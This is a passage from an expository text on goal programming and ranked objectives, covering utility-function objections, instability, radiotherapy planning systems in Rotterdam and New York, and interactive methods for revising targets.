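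An accidental reserve is a poor way to get stability, though. If the managers want three spare hours, the modeller can limit the plan to 97 hours, and within that limit the plan of 7 and 90 units is efficient. Running the efficiency step by default therefore seems right, provided the managers also see the plan from before the step, because an improvement that appears to sacrifice nothing may use up something they wanted to keep.

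### What a strict ranking refuses

Requiring an efficient solution doesn't address the objection about refused trade-offs. Making 20 and 80 units and making 25 and 75 are both efficient plans, but with emissions ranked first and a target of 120, the model rules out the second plan however much extra profit it brings.

Below the target, the opposite happens. Once emissions are at 119, cutting them further does not improve the objective, and the model will accept another unit of emissions for any gain in profit, however small. A unit of emissions therefore has infinite weight relative to profit just above 120 and zero weight just below it. That makes sense if 120 is a legal limit enforced by a closure order, but hardly anyone has such preferences if 120 is a round number from a planning meeting.

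### Why no utility function can express it

Economists state the objection more formally. A utility function gives each outcome a real number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. The negative of the total penalty is a utility function for a weighted goal program, but no utility function can represent a strict ranking of continuous quantities.

To see why, first suppose that there are no targets, that lower emissions always take priority, and that profit only breaks ties. Suppose also that a utility function u exists.

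1. At any emissions level e, the managers prefer a profit of 210 to one of 200. So u(e, 210) is greater than u(e, 200), and there is a gap between the two on the number line.
2. At any lower level e′, even the smaller profit beats the larger profit at e, because emissions come first. So u(e′, 200) is greater than u(e, 210), and the gaps for different emissions levels never overlap.
3. Every gap contains at least one fraction, meaning a ratio of two whole numbers. As the gaps don't overlap, each emissions level has a fraction to itself.
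4. A continuous range has more points than there are fractions. One can write all the fractions in a numbered list, but not all the points between 100 and 200. There aren't enough fractions to go round, so u can't exist.

The proof depends on emissions being continuous. If the workshop measured them in whole units up to a fixed maximum, large enough weights would reproduce the priority ranking, as they do for small groups of airline pilots with whole-number scores.

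A target of 120 only partly changes the argument. All emissions levels up to 120 are equally good, so together they supply a single gap and no contradiction. Above 120, the goal program measures the excess, so every amount of excess is a new level and the proof works as before for emissions between 120 and 200. If there are three goals, the proof also works below 120, because any reduction in profit shortfall takes priority over deliveries.

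No utility function can express strict ranks combined with misses measured by size, but one can express strict ranks if all misses count the same, as in Simon's model. Suppose the managers care first about whether emissions meet the limit, by any margin, and then about profit. Give every outcome a score equal to its profit, plus 1,000 if emissions meet the limit. Profit in the workshop never exceeds 300, so this is a proper utility function, although it jumps at the emissions limit of 120.

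González-Pachón and Romero accept the mathematics but blame careless use of the ranked form rather than the form itself. They say the utility function is missing only because the preferences behind a ranking are not continuous. For example, if one plan exceeds the emissions target by a tiny amount and earns 1,000, and another meets the target and earns 1, the second wins however tiny the excess is. Once the excess reaches zero, the first wins. They think the modeller should ask whether the decision maker's preferences really jump like this, and use weights if they don't.

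This reply is fair, but it makes the ranked form correct only for people who would refuse every exchange, and few published models include evidence that anyone checked this. The missing utility function also matters less for a single answer than it may seem, because in any one linear problem suitable weights give the same plan as the ranking. Weights of 3, 2 and 1 were enough for the workshop. The ranking and those weights can lead to different plans when the problem changes. If a new process let the workshop earn 2 units of profit for each extra unit of emissions, with no effect on deliveries, the weights would favour the exchange but the ranking would rule it out.

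### The Coast Guard model and its corners

People who had helped build the Coast Guard's oil spill model also raised the utility objection. In 1978, Harrald and colleagues wrote the Coast Guard's programme as a linear problem with several objectives and examined how well goal programming suited it. They pointed out that preemptive ranking is incompatible with preferences that a utility function can express.

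They also noticed that the best solutions of ordinary linear goal programs tend to lie at extreme points, the corners of the region of possible plans. The same happens in the workshop example when we keep the original targets of 120, 260 and 90, give emissions and deliveries a weight of 1 each, and vary the weight on profit.

| Weight on profit | Units made | Emissions | Profit | Deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
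| Below 1 | 10 and 90 | 110 | 210 | 90 |
| Between 1 and 2 | 20 and 80 | 120 | 220 | 80 |
| Above 2 | 60 and 40 | 160 | 260 | 40 |

These are the same three plans that the six rankings produced. Managers who want a plan in between, such as 40 and 60 units, can't get it by adjusting the weights. At a weight of exactly 2, all the plans from 20 and 80 to 60 and 40 tie, and a simplex solver will normally return one of the two ends. Weights of 1.99 and 2.01 lead to plans that differ by 40 units of each product.

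So the objection about corners applies to weighted models as much as to ranked ones. The managers can reach a plan between the corners by changing a target. If profit is ranked first with a target of 240, the plan is 40 and 60 units. The reference point method can also reach a plan between the corners, because it balances the amounts by which the plan misses its targets.

Harrald and colleagues also mention problems with more general models that approximate preferences by a sum of separate terms, one for each goal. In such a sum, a missed delivery counts as equally harmful whether profit is high or low, which might not be true for a workshop close to bankruptcy.

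### Small changes and large jumps

Another weakness of ranked programs is that an arbitrarily small change in their coefficients can move the solution a long way. Ogryczak and Lahoda credit this finding to a 1985 paper by the Russian mathematician M. G. Klepikova.

Suppose both products in a simplified workshop earn 2 per unit, and the managers want as much profit as possible first and low emissions second. All plans that use the full 100 hours earn 200, so the managers choose the one with the lowest emissions, which makes 100 units of the second product and emits 100. If the accountants then correct the profit on the first product from 2 to 2.001, making 100 units of it earns 200.1, more than any other plan. The managers must switch to that plan, which raises profit by 0.1 and doubles emissions to 200.

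A difference of 0.1 at the first level decides between two solutions just as a difference of 100 would, and the lower goal matters only when the first level is exactly tied. In practice, the profit on a product is an estimate whose third decimal place is noise.

An attainable target avoids this problem. With a profit target of 190, 95 units of the second product are enough before and after the correction, and emissions stay at 95. A tolerance on profit would also help, as would any target comfortably below the maximum, but a target exactly at the maximum would not. If the managers ask for 200 and the second product turns out to earn 1.999 instead of 2, they can meet the target only by making 100 units of the first product.

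Ogryczak and Lahoda add that changing the target levels is less risky because, under reasonable assumptions, a small change in a target moves the solution of a ranked goal program only slightly. They do not extend this result to the weights within a priority level, where a small change can still make the solution jump.

### Which objections survive

By the mid-1980s, goal programming had caused a good deal of argument in the journals. Hannan, in *An assessment of some criticisms of goal programming* (1985), weighed how serious the alleged shortcomings were and tried to identify when the method is easiest to defend in theory. Min and Storbeck (1991) granted that some of the criticism was valid but traced much of it to confusion about the underlying theory. González-Pachón and Romero more bluntly accuse the critics of "making a mountain out of a molehill" over dominated answers.

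The defenders are right that dominated answers are no reason to give up target levels. Masud and Hwang's 1981 repair adds one priority level and takes one more run, and other researchers have since extended the repairs to nonlinear and integer problems. A dominated answer today is a sign that the modeller or the software skipped a step. That still happens, so the check is worth doing.

The objection to ranking is harder to dismiss as confusion. Harrald and his co-authors knew the Coast Guard model first-hand. Their point about utility is mathematically correct, and the reply to it limits where anyone should use a ranked model. The objection about instability also holds, mainly for top-ranked goals whose targets are at or beyond the best possible value. Such targets are common because people like to aim high.

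The managers can check for refused trade-offs using the shadow prices that linear programming software already reports. A limit's shadow price is the amount the current objective would gain if the limit were one unit looser. In the workshop's second step, the emissions limit has a shadow price of one unit of profit. If profit is in thousands of dollars and emissions are in tonnes, the managers give up $1,000 of profit by refusing one more tonne of emissions. They may be happy with that, but the ranking would require the same choice at $50,000 a tonne. A manager who would take the money at that rate needs a looser target or a weight.

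## A ranked goal list in daily use: planning radiotherapy

The workshop problem has only two products and can be solved on paper. A radiotherapy plan for head and neck cancer has roughly 10,000 unknowns and 20 to 30 objectives, and every patient needs a new one. A Rotterdam hospital has made such plans from ranked goals since 2010, and a New York hospital has done so since 2017. Both had to deal with dominated answers, trade-offs ruled out by the ranking, and goals that left no room for those below them.

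### Enough dose to the tumour, little to the organs

Radiation kills tumour cells but also damages the healthy tissue around them. More than half of all cancer patients receive it, alone or with other treatments, according to van Haveren (2021), in *Automatic Configuration of Fast Automated Multi-Objective Treatment Planning in Radiotherapy*. The planner starts from a scan that shows the tumour and the nearby organs. Software divides the body into small blocks called voxels, and each beam into narrow sub-beams whose intensities the treatment machine can vary. If x lists the intensities and d lists the doses in the voxels, then

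d = Ax,

where each entry of A is the dose that one voxel receives from one unit of one sub-beam. The unit of dose is the gray (Gy).

In manual planning, a planner adjusts the software's settings by trial and error until the plan looks acceptable. The result depends on the planner's skill and the time available. There is also no single correct plan to compare it with. Van Haveren expects that different physicians, shown the same set of plans, would often choose different ones.

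### The Rotterdam wish-list

For each type of cancer, the Rotterdam hospital Erasmus MC uses a fixed list of limits and ranked goals, which its staff call a wish-list. *Fast and fuzzy multi-objective radiotherapy treatment plan generation* (van Haveren, Ogryczak and colleagues, 2017) prints the full list for head and neck cancer. Ogryczak had earlier combined priority levels with the reference point method.

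The prescribed dose is 46 Gy. The hard constraints limit the dose to 48.3 Gy (105% of the prescription) in every part of the tumour area, salivary glands, mouth and larynx. They also limit it to 38 Gy at any point in the spinal cord and brainstem, and to 30 Gy at any point in the cochleas, in the inner ear. Eighteen priorities rank below these constraints.

| Priority | Structure | Goal |
|---|---|---|
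| 1 | Tumour area | tumour measure of 0.4 |
| 2, 3 | Parotid glands, then submandibular glands | mean dose of 39 Gy |
| 4 | Shell 0.5 cm from the tumour area | maximum of 43.7 Gy |
| 5 | Parotid glands | mean of 30 Gy |
| 6 | Shell at 1.5 cm | maximum of 36.8 Gy |
| 7 | Parotid glands | mean of 20 Gy |
| 8 | Shells at 3 and 4 cm | 20.9 and 16.1 Gy, on an average that stresses high doses |
| 9 | Oral cavity | mean of 39 Gy |
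| 10 | Spinal cord and brainstem | maximum of 30 Gy |
| 11 | Outer 2 cm of the body | maximum of 41.4 Gy |
| 12, 13, 14 | Larynx, swallowing muscles, oesophagus | mean of 34.5 Gy |
| 15 | Cochleas | maximum of 23 Gy |
| 16, 17 | Parotid glands, then submandibular glands | mean of 10 Gy |
| 18 | All other tissue | mean as low as possible |

The parotid and submandibular glands produce saliva. The shells are imaginary layers around the tumour area, used to make the dose fall off steeply outside it. The spinal cord, brainstem and cochleas each have a hard limit and a lower goal.

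The tumour measure at the top is

LTCP = (1/M) Σ exp[0.82 (46 − dj)],

where M is the number of voxels in the tumour area and dj is the dose in voxel j. The name stands for logarithmic tumour control probability, and lower values are better. If every voxel received exactly 46 Gy, the measure would be 1, and an even dose of about 47.1 Gy would bring it down to 0.4. Underdosed spots raise it very quickly. A voxel at 41 Gy adds as much as 60 voxels at 46 Gy. If just 1% of the tumour area received only 41 Gy, that part alone would contribute 0.6, and the plan would miss the goal however well it treated the rest.

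The list marks 0.4 as sufficient, so the software is neither rewarded nor penalised for going lower, and it may raise the tumour dose further if that happens to spare an organ. This makes 0.4 an aspiration level in Simon's sense. The only other goal marked as sufficient is the one for the nearest shell. For all the others, the software first tries to reach the goal and then to improve on it.

### Why the parotid glands appear four times

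A salivary gland that receives a mean dose of 39 Gy has a modelled complication risk of roughly 50%, so reducing the dose to that level ranks immediately after treating the tumour. A lower dose would be better still, but each further gray of reduction matters less relative to the harm to other organs. The list therefore sets goals of 39, 30 and 20 Gy at priorities 2, 5 and 7, and of 10 Gy only at priority 16.

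Suppose one plan gives the parotid glands a mean of 12 Gy and the oral cavity 45 Gy, and another gives them 19 Gy and 39 Gy. If the list had a single parotid goal of 10 Gy at priority 2, the first plan would win whatever the dose to the oral cavity. On the actual list, both plans meet the parotid goals of 39, 30 and 20 Gy. If they also do equally well on the shells, the second plan wins at priority 9 because it gives the oral cavity a lower dose.

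This partly answers the objection that a strict ranking gives one objective infinite weight. The parotid glands still have absolute priority over the oral cavity, but only until their mean dose is down to 20 Gy. After that, the oral cavity comes first until its dose is down to 39 Gy. The physicians never have to state how many grays to the mouth are worth one gray to a gland, although the steps imply a rough figure. Modest goals near the top also leave room for those further down, which matters in a list with 18 levels.

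### How the hospital arrived at the list

Ranked planning reached radiotherapy around 2007, when three groups published methods. Breedveld, Storchi and colleagues in Rotterdam described a first version of theirs in *A novel approach to multi-criteria inverse planning for IMRT* (2007). If the goals conflicted, their software loosened those with the lowest priority until a plan existed, then tightened them again in order of rank, past their original levels if possible. For instance, if the goal was 40% and a plan gave 43.21% of an organ more than the critical dose, the software would relax the goal to 44% and later try 43%. Breedveld and colleagues tuned their goal list for rectal cancer on four patients and tested it on four others.

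The later wish-lists were developed in a similar way. Physicians, physicists and planning staff write a simple first list, and the software uses it to make plans for past patients, typically five to ten. The team studies the plans, changes the list and runs it again. At first the team uses the manual plans for the same patients as a guide and tries to improve on them. It stops when nobody can think of a change that would make the plans better.

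Few of the published goal programs in earlier sections had a similar check. Clinicians find it easier to say that a plan gives the larynx too much dose than to name the right target in advance. But the finished list reflects one team's judgement and the anatomy of a few patients. It also applies the same order to everyone with that type of cancer, though a professional singer might rank the larynx higher than twelfth.

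By late 2014, the hospital was using the system, Erasmus-iCycle, to plan treatment for about 600 patients a year.

### Two phases and a 3% allowance

The software goes down the list twice. In the first phase, it minimises each objective within the limits set so far, then adds a limit on that objective. If the goal can be met, the limit is the goal itself, even if the software found a lower value. If not, the limit is the lowest value found plus 3%.

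Suppose the software reaches priority 2 and finds that the lowest possible mean dose to the parotid glands is 25 Gy. It sets the limit at 39 Gy and leaves the 14 Gy difference available for later goals. If the lowest possible mean dose were 42 Gy, the limit would be 3% above that, or 43.26 Gy.

The second phase goes through the objectives again in order of rank and improves each as far as the limits allow. Van Haveren shows how the phases fit together with a short list for two objectives, f1 and f2, both of which should be low. The goals are 10 for f1, 11 for f2, 2 for f1 and 5 for f2, in that order. Without the 3%, the method minimises the following six quantities, one after another:

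max(f1, 10), max(f2, 11), max(f1, 2), max(f2, 5), f1, f2.

The first four are an ordinary preemptive goal program, because max(f1, 10) is 10 plus any excess over 10. The last two are the second phase. Like the extra priority level that Masud and Hwang added, they rule out dominated answers, but they take the surpluses in order instead of adding them up.

In one of van Haveren's test problems, with f2 limited to 11, the minimum of f1 is 4. That misses the goal of 2, so the limit on f1 is set to 4.12. The extra room allows f2 to fall from 11 to 10.78, which gives the published solution of f1 = 4.12 and f2 = 10.78.

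Van Haveren gives two reasons for the allowance. One is the instability that Klepikova described in 1985, since rounding errors could determine the rest of the plan if a limit were set exactly at the computed minimum. The other is that physicians will usually accept a slightly higher dose to one organ if several others benefit.

However, the allowance is 3% regardless of what it achieves. Van Haveren and colleagues found that it generally gave satisfactory trade-offs but could sometimes move a plan from one steep part of the set of efficient plans to another. The software has to set the limit at each level without information about how much it will worsen or improve the results for lower-ranked goals.

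All these steps take time. A head and neck plan needed 28 separate optimisations on average, even though the software skips those it can. If the current plan already meets a goal, the software adds the limit without optimising. If a gland's dose could not be reduced to 30 Gy, the software does not try for 20 Gy.

### Which plan physicians chose

Voet, Dirkx and colleagues (2013), in *Toward fully automated multicriterial plan generation*, tested the Rotterdam system in daily practice on 20 randomly selected head and neck patients, 13 of whom also received a boost, an extra course of radiation. Each time a plan was needed, the treating physician chose between an automatic plan and one that a planner had made by hand. The planners weren't told beforehand whether their plan would be compared with an automatic one. The physicians chose the automatic plan in 32 of 33 comparisons.

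The automatic plans lowered the modelled risk of complications by an average of 2.4% for the parotid glands and 6.5% for the submandibular glands. The mean dose to the oral cavity fell by 2.8 Gy. In 15 of the 20 patients, the automatic plan also covered the tumour area better.

This is good evidence that the system made better plans than the hospital's planners did at the time, but weaker evidence that ranking the goals caused the improvement. The software also chose the beam directions, while the planners chose theirs by hand, and part of the gain may have come from that. A fully automatic method based on weights might have done well too.

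The study also cannot show whether patients lived longer or whether their cancer returned less often. A model estimated the complication risks from the dose. Confirming a difference of a few per cent in those risks by measuring how much saliva patients produced a year later would take far more than 20 patients.

### Softening the strict order

In a 2017 study, van Haveren and colleagues replaced the long series of optimisations with a single one. Their lexicographic reference point method uses a list of reference points instead of just one. With two objectives, the first point might be (50, 50), the second (30, 40) and the third (20, 10). Between the first and second points, the first objective should improve by 20 and the second by 10. Between the second and third, they should improve by 10 and 30, so the emphasis shifts to the second objective. The software follows the path through these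 points until the hard constraints stop it.

If it stopped exactly there, it would ignore how cheap a further gain might be. The method therefore minimises

max si + Σ ρi si,

where si measures how far objective i still has to go along the path. This has the same form as the score in the ordinary reference point method, but the trade-off parameters ρi can be as large as 1 instead of tiny, so a big gain on one objective can outweigh a small loss on another. In one of van Haveren's test problems, parameters of 0.01 lead to results of 1.50 and 5.47. With parameters of 0.5 and 1, the results are 1.56 and 4.50.

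Reference point methods reward every improvement, so the software would have kept raising the tumour dose at the organs' expense. To prevent this, the researchers replaced the tumour measure f with max(f, 0.4), which removes any reward for lowering f below 0.4.

They then made plans for 15 head and neck patients with both methods. All the plans scored 0.4 on the tumour measure. For most patients and organs the differences were small, with medians around zero, but a few patients benefited a lot. In one case, the modelled risk for the right submandibular gland fell by 12.9 percentage points. Another patient's plan delivered a much lower dose to the oesophagus and one of the swallowing muscles, in return for a slightly less steep fall-off around the tumour. Maximum doses to the spinal cord and brainstem were usually lower, though the researchers saw little clinical benefit in that unless a patient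 later needed radiation again.

So the strict order had ruled out real trade-offs, but they mattered only in some patients. In an earlier comparison on 30 prostate patients, where the goals conflict less, the plans were almost identical. The two-phase method was also not perfectly strict, since it already had repeated goals and the 3% allowance. A textbook ranking with one goal per organ would probably have done worse.

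The clearest gain was in speed. Mean computing time fell from 209.2 to 9.5 minutes for the head and neck plans, and from 12.4 to 1.2 minutes for the prostate plans. Patients receive treatment in up to 40 daily sessions, and their anatomy changes a little from day to day. A plan that takes a few minutes to compute could be remade while the patient waits.

The faster method needs tuning before use. The software can derive the reference points from an existing wish-list, but the researchers had to find the trade-off parameters by trial on a training set, using plans from the two-phase method as the standard. This can take a long time with 20 to 30 objectives, and van Haveren's later work looked for ways to automate it. The 2017 comparison also relied on dose figures and modelled risks, whereas in the 2013 study a physician chose between the plans.

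### ECHO in New York

Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York uses far fewer levels. Its system is called ECHO, for expedited constrained hierarchical optimization. Essential requirements, such as the maximum dose to the spinal cord, are hard constraints from the start. A poster by Zarepisheh, Hong and colleagues, *Automated IMRT Treatment Planning using Expedited Constrained Hierarchical Optimization (ECHO)*, sets out three steps:

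1. Maximise how well the plan covers the tumour area.
2. Minimise the doses to organs, while letting the first result slip a little.
3. Make the beams' intensity patterns as smooth as possible, while letting both earlier results slip a little.

Later descriptions list only the first two steps. The hard constraints rank above the tumour, so if a tumour lies against the spinal cord, the cord's limit determines how much of the tumour can get the full dose. All the organs share one level, so the balance between them depends on the hard limits and on how the modellers combine the organ doses into one objective. In Rotterdam, by contrast, the organs' ranks settle conflicts between them.

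Some clinical limits are hard to compute. ECHO's rules for lung cancer, for example, allow at most half of the heart to receive more than 30 Gy, according to *Deep Learning 3D Dose Prediction for Conventional Lung IMRT* (2021). The software has to choose which half, and the number of possible choices is enormous. *Automated and Clinically Optimal Treatment Planning for Cancer Radiotherapy*, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center's slides for a 2021 operations research award, compares an exact method for such limits, which took about 15 hours, with a shortcut that took three minutes.

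Before using the system on patients, Zarepisheh, Hong and colleagues made new plans for 75 past cases of tumours near the spine and compared them with the plans the hospital had used (*Automated intensity modulated treatment planning*, 2019).

| Measure | Average change with ECHO |
|---|---|
| Dose reaching at least 95% of the tumour area | 1% better |
| Maximum dose to the spinal cord | 6% better |
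| Maximum dose to the oesophagus | 14% better |
| How closely the dose follows the tumour's shape | 15% better |
| Dose to the most exposed skin | 3% worse |

The system's developers made the comparison using finished cases, so it is less convincing than the Rotterdam test, in which physicians chose plans for patients under treatment. The manual plans also used a different technique, in which the machine moves around the patient in arcs while the beam is on. The percentages therefore reflect the combined effect of changing the software and the delivery method.

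The hospital began treating patients with ECHO plans in April 2017. By October 2022 it had treated over 6,000 patients with 6,764 plans, as Hong, Zhou and colleagues report in *Automated clinical-criteria-driven optimal planning*. The median time to produce a plan was 27 minutes, with a range from 7 minutes to more than three hours. One run of ECHO was enough for 88% of prostate plans but only 63% of spine plans and 61% of lung plans. Planners most often reran spine and prostate cases because the plan had missed some of the clinical criteria, and lung cases because they had changed the beams.

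The latest account is a 2026 conference abstract by Zarepisheh, Jhanwar and colleagues, *Automated and flexible radiotherapy treatment planning with ECHO*. It reports over 10,000 treatments, including more than 2,000 difficult cases in which patients received radiation near the spine for a second time. The count is probably old, because Zarepisheh's web page already gave more than 10,000 in May 2024. Planning now takes about half a day instead of a full day. The abstract also reports a version for treatment in arcs. In 20 past lung cases, its plans covered the tumour at least as well as the manual plans and spared the organs about equally.

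Shorter planning matters most to patients in severe pain, some of whom can now start treatment on the same day. *Automated and Clinically Optimal Radiotherapy Cancer Treatment Planning*, a page from INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, reports that the usual wait between the planning scan and the first treatment has fallen from five days to four. It also says that the better plans "are thus expected to improve outcomes". That is a reasonable expectation, but these comparisons, like the Rotterdam studies, measured doses and time, not survival or side effects. A trial that measured those outcomes would have to assign patients to automatic or manual plans at random, and physicians who strongly prefer one of the plans might be reluctant to take part.

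### Commercial versions and recent studies

Both systems are now in commercial software. The equipment maker Elekta adapted the Rotterdam method under the name mCycle and recently launched it as ElektaONE AutoPlanning, according to *Proof of concept of fully automated adaptive workflow* (2025). That study built its own wish-list for head and neck cancer and validated it on 20 patients, each with a manual and an automatic plan. A hospital that buys the software still has to tune and check a list. RaySearch, another supplier, included ECHO in the 2025 version of its planning system, according to AuntMinnie's *RaySearch launches v2025 RayStation*.

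Varian's Ethos system uses a looser ranking. Users give each clinical goal a priority from 1 to 4, and the software adjusts its internal objectives to raise an overall quality score, addressing unmet higher-priority goals first. In the prostate study *Automated treatment planning of prostate stereotactic body radiotherapy with focal boosting*, users saw a quick preview of the dose, then changed or reordered the goals. In Rotterdam, by contrast, the list stays the same for every patient in a group.

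A fixed list is useful in research because it makes plans consistent. *Automated Planning for Bias-Free Validation of Discrete Proton Arc Therapy* (2025) compared four ways of aiming proton beams at throat cancers. All the plans came from one wish-list, so no planner could favour one technique by working harder on it. *Deep Learning 3D Dose Prediction for Conventional Lung IMRT* used ECHO to make consistent plans for 120 lung patients, for training a neural network to predict doses. *Trading robustness* (2025) applied the two-phase method to robust planning, which aims for plans that still work if, for example, the patient lies in a slightly different position. It also tried the main alternative, in which the software computes a range of efficient plans and the clinician picks one after seeing them.

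Remaking a plan at each session, with the patient on the table, leaves little time for such a choice, so the priorities have to be set in advance. *Automated planning architectures for online adaptive radiotherapy* (2026), a review of commercial systems, considers ECHO's hierarchy relevant because these decisions must be quick and consistent, but finds no evidence yet that it works as a commercial product for daily replanning. The review favours stating priorities openly over leaving them implicit in numerical weights. It adds that when a system adjusts its objectives automatically, as Ethos does, the benefit to patients still depends on the template of goals, the patient's anatomy and how well the hospital has validated the results.

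## Revising target levels after seeing results

The Rotterdam staff revised their wish-list using past patients' cases and then kept it fixed for new patients. Managers who face a decision only once have no past cases to practise on, so they have to revise their targets while they decide, after seeing what they must give up to meet the first ones. Organisations that set targets every year revise them too, and company records show roughly how far one year's result moves the next year's target.

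### Raising one minimum at a time

Nijkamp and Spronk (1979), in *Analysis of Production and Location Decisions by Means of Multi-Criteria Analysis*, considered goal programming one of the stronger methods available. They thought its main drawback was how much the decision maker has to state in advance: target levels, priority levels, and weights within each level. In their interactive version, the decision maker supplies this information gradually, in response to results.

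Suppose higher is better for every objective. The analyst maximises each objective alone and notes two values for each one. One is the best it can reach, and the other is the lowest it falls to when another objective is at its best. The session then runs as follows:

1. Set a minimum for each objective at its lowest noted value. Show the decision maker these minimums next to the best values still attainable.
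2. Stop if the minimums are satisfactory. Otherwise, ask which objective to improve first.
3. Raise that objective's minimum to the next level the decision maker has in mind.
4. Maximise each objective again within the new minimums, and show how far the best attainable values have fallen.
5. If the decision maker thinks the gain is worth the loss, keep the new minimum and return to step 2. If not, try the value halfway between the old minimum and the refused one.

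In the workshop, a ceiling of 120 on emissions would lower the best attainable profit from 300 to 220 and leave the best attainable deliveries at 100. The managers would see the lost profit before they accepted the ceiling, instead of agreeing to it in advance by ranking emissions first. They can still apply a strict order in the interactive version by improving one objective as far as possible before turning to the next.

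### A session at a brick factory

Nijkamp and Spronk illustrate the method with an invented factory that makes two kinds of brick. Its managers can't write down a profit formula, because the market is uncertain and a new machine keeps causing trouble. They have contracts for 4 million bricks of the first kind, and the machine runs best at about 6 million. The second kind is more profitable, so they want to make as many of those as possible.

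If the factory makes 9 million of the second kind, it can make only 2 million of the first, but if it cuts the second to 8 million, it can make 6 million of the first. The published figures imply that, between these points, each extra million of the first kind reduces output of the second by a quarter of a million.

| Round | Minimums, first and second kind (millions) | Best still attainable (millions) | Managers' answer |
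|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 and 8 | 6 and 9 | raise the first kind |
| 1 | 4 and 8 | 6 and 8.5 | accept, then raise the second kind |
| 2 | 4 and 8.5 | 4 and 8.5 | refuse |
| 3 | 4 and 8.25 | 5 and 8.5 | accept, then raise the first kind |
| 4 | 5 and 8.25 | 5 and 8.25 | accept and stop |

In round 2, the higher minimum for the second kind would have cut the best attainable output of the first from 6 million to 4 million. The managers thought this cut was too large, so the next proposed minimum was 8.25 million, halfway between 8 and 8.5. After round 4, the minimums equalled the best attainable values and only one plan was left, without anyone having stated a weight.

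The procedure has no step for lowering a minimum that the managers have already accepted. If they change their minds about an earlier answer, they have to start again.

Some users applied the method for purposes other than finding a single best plan. In *A Feasibility Study of Economic and Environmental Scenarios*, Spronk and Veeneklaas (1983) used it to find out whether several contrasting scenarios for Dutch economic policy were attainable. This use is modest but sensible for a government whose parties disagree about the targets. In *Integrated policy analysis by means of interactive learning models*, Nijkamp and Spronk (1982) applied the method to the industrial heartland of Western Europe and presented it as a way for policymakers to learn.

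### What users do with interactive methods

Experiments with real users go back at least to *Comparative Evaluation of Some Interactive Approaches to Multicriterion Optimization* (Wallenius, 1975), in which business students and managers planned production, stock and labour for a fictitious company using two interactive methods and simple trial and error. Buchanan (1994) had 24 management students solve two different problems with three methods, and found that the students varied significantly in which method they preferred.

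A much larger experiment comes from Afsar, Silvennoinen and colleagues (2024), in *An experimental design for comparing interactive methods based on their desirable properties*. At the University of Malaga, 164 students looked for a good balance between economic, social and environmental indicators. Each student used one of three methods:

- E-NAUTILUS starts from a plan that is poor on every objective. The user moves towards efficient plans in a preset number of rounds and gains on every objective in each round.
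- NIMBUS shows an efficient plan. The user says which objectives should improve, which should stay as they are and which may get worse.
- The reference point method here returns four efficient plans for each set of target levels the user names.

| | E-NAUTILUS | NIMBUS | Reference point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 64 | 44 | 56 |
| Did not reach the fourth round | none | about 45% | about 36% |
| Started again at least once | 9% | 43% | 18% |
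| Stopped because they were satisfied | 78% | 91% | 71% |
| Felt tired (1 to 7) | 3.0 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Satisfied with the chosen plan (1 to 7) | 5.1 | 5.7 | 4.8 |

Many NIMBUS and reference point users stopped early, though the number of restarts suggests that some explored more than their round counts indicate. Most said they had found a satisfactory plan, which is why a satisficer would stop. Their answers don't show whether another round would have produced a plan they liked better. All the E-NAUTILUS users went further, but eight stopped only because they had completed the preset rounds.

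The poor ratings for the reference point method matter for goal programming because its users set target levels, just as managers do in goal programming. Sixteen of the 56 stopped because they couldn't reach a satisfactory plan or couldn't use the method properly. The group also reported having to work harder than the other two groups. Afsar and colleagues note that a target level is simple to give in principle, but the students seemed to struggle to decide which levels would produce a plan they wanted. The students were about 19 on average and had nothing at stake, so managers who know their own factory might do better.

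#### Anchoring and stopping early

People's final choices can also depend on where they start, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Buchanan and Corner tested for it in *The effects of anchoring in interactive multiple criteria decision making solution methods* (1997), using a problem with three objectives. Some participants searched freely, while others used the Zionts–Wallenius method, in which the software infers weights from the user's judgements about pairs of options. The starting point influenced the final choice in the Zionts–Wallenius method but had no significant effect in the free search. Buchanan and Corner suggested that the structure of a method affects how strongly it anchors its users.

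In the same year, Pekka Korhonen and Jyrki Wallenius drew similar lessons from their own experiments and practice. According to Ceyhan (2026) in *ParetoChat*, they found that people return to options they had discarded, make mistakes, and often stop after a few rounds. People may stop because they are satisfied or tired, or because a loss on one objective matters more to them than an equal gain on another, which makes every move away from the current plan look bad. Ceyhan considers many of these questions still unresolved.

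Ceyhan's own system lets people revise their preferences in ordinary language. A language model turns each request into weights or a ranking, and a conventional solver then solves the resulting problem. In one test at the delivery company Just Eat Takeaway, the system had to assign 449 orders to 284 couriers, and the user asked for the lowest possible delivery delay. The system gave delay a weight of 0.8 and produced a plan with a total delay of 288 minutes. The user asked how much lower it could go and got the same plan again. After a third request, the system raised the weight to 0.9 and the delay fell to 285 minutes.

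The system put delay strictly first only when the user named the lexicographic method. The new plan was dominated, because the delay stayed at 285 minutes and pickups ran 10 minutes late in total instead of 4. This could happen because the company's solver does not guarantee optimal answers. The weights had done no harm this time, but the user had asked for a strict priority three times and received a trade-off each time. Ceyhan proposes showing users the weights or ranking behind every plan so that they can correct them.

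### Learning or making do

A decision maker who lowers a target after seeing the results may have learned something from them, but may also be persuading themselves that they wanted whatever was available.

Some revision clearly comes from learning. In the Malaga experiment, users of all three methods worked out that the economic and environmental indicators conflicted most. Sixty per cent of all the students said some solutions had surprised them, and one had not known that maximising the economic indicator would leave the environmental one so low. People unaware of a conflict this strong have poor grounds for their first targets, so it would be odd to hold them to those targets.

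Preferences themselves also seem to change. *Introducing Interactions in Multi-Objective Optimization of Software Architectures* (2023) reports that some participants' preferences changed as they made choices, and it records a call for a way to return to earlier points in the search. The participants may have been discovering what they valued, but it is equally possible that the options on the screen were shaping it.

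Satisfaction ratings can't show whether a manager revised a target because of the first plan shown. Suppose one of the workshop's managers wants 90 deliveries, sees a plan with 40 and decides that 40 is enough. The manager will report being satisfied whether or not that plan decided the answer. A better test is to start again from a different plan. If the manager reaches about the same answer from both starting points, the first plan probably didn't decide it. In Buchanan and Corner's study, participants' answers depended on the starting point with one method but were roughly the same from different starting points with the other.

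The experiments give stronger evidence that people learn what is possible than that they learn what they want. Writing down a reason for each change would help, because a colleague can check a reason like "each extra delivery costs one unit of profit", whereas "40 looks reasonable" could justify any number.

### Cyert and March's rule

An organisation that sets a target every year has a long series of results to learn from. In 1963 Richard Cyert and James March proposed a formula for how it does so, where Simon had said only that aspiration levels rise when search goes well and fall when it goes badly. Luo and Shinkle (2024), in *Environmental Context and Organizational Aspiration Determination*, write it as

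A(t) = a₁A(t−1) + a₂P(t−1) + a₃C(t−1).

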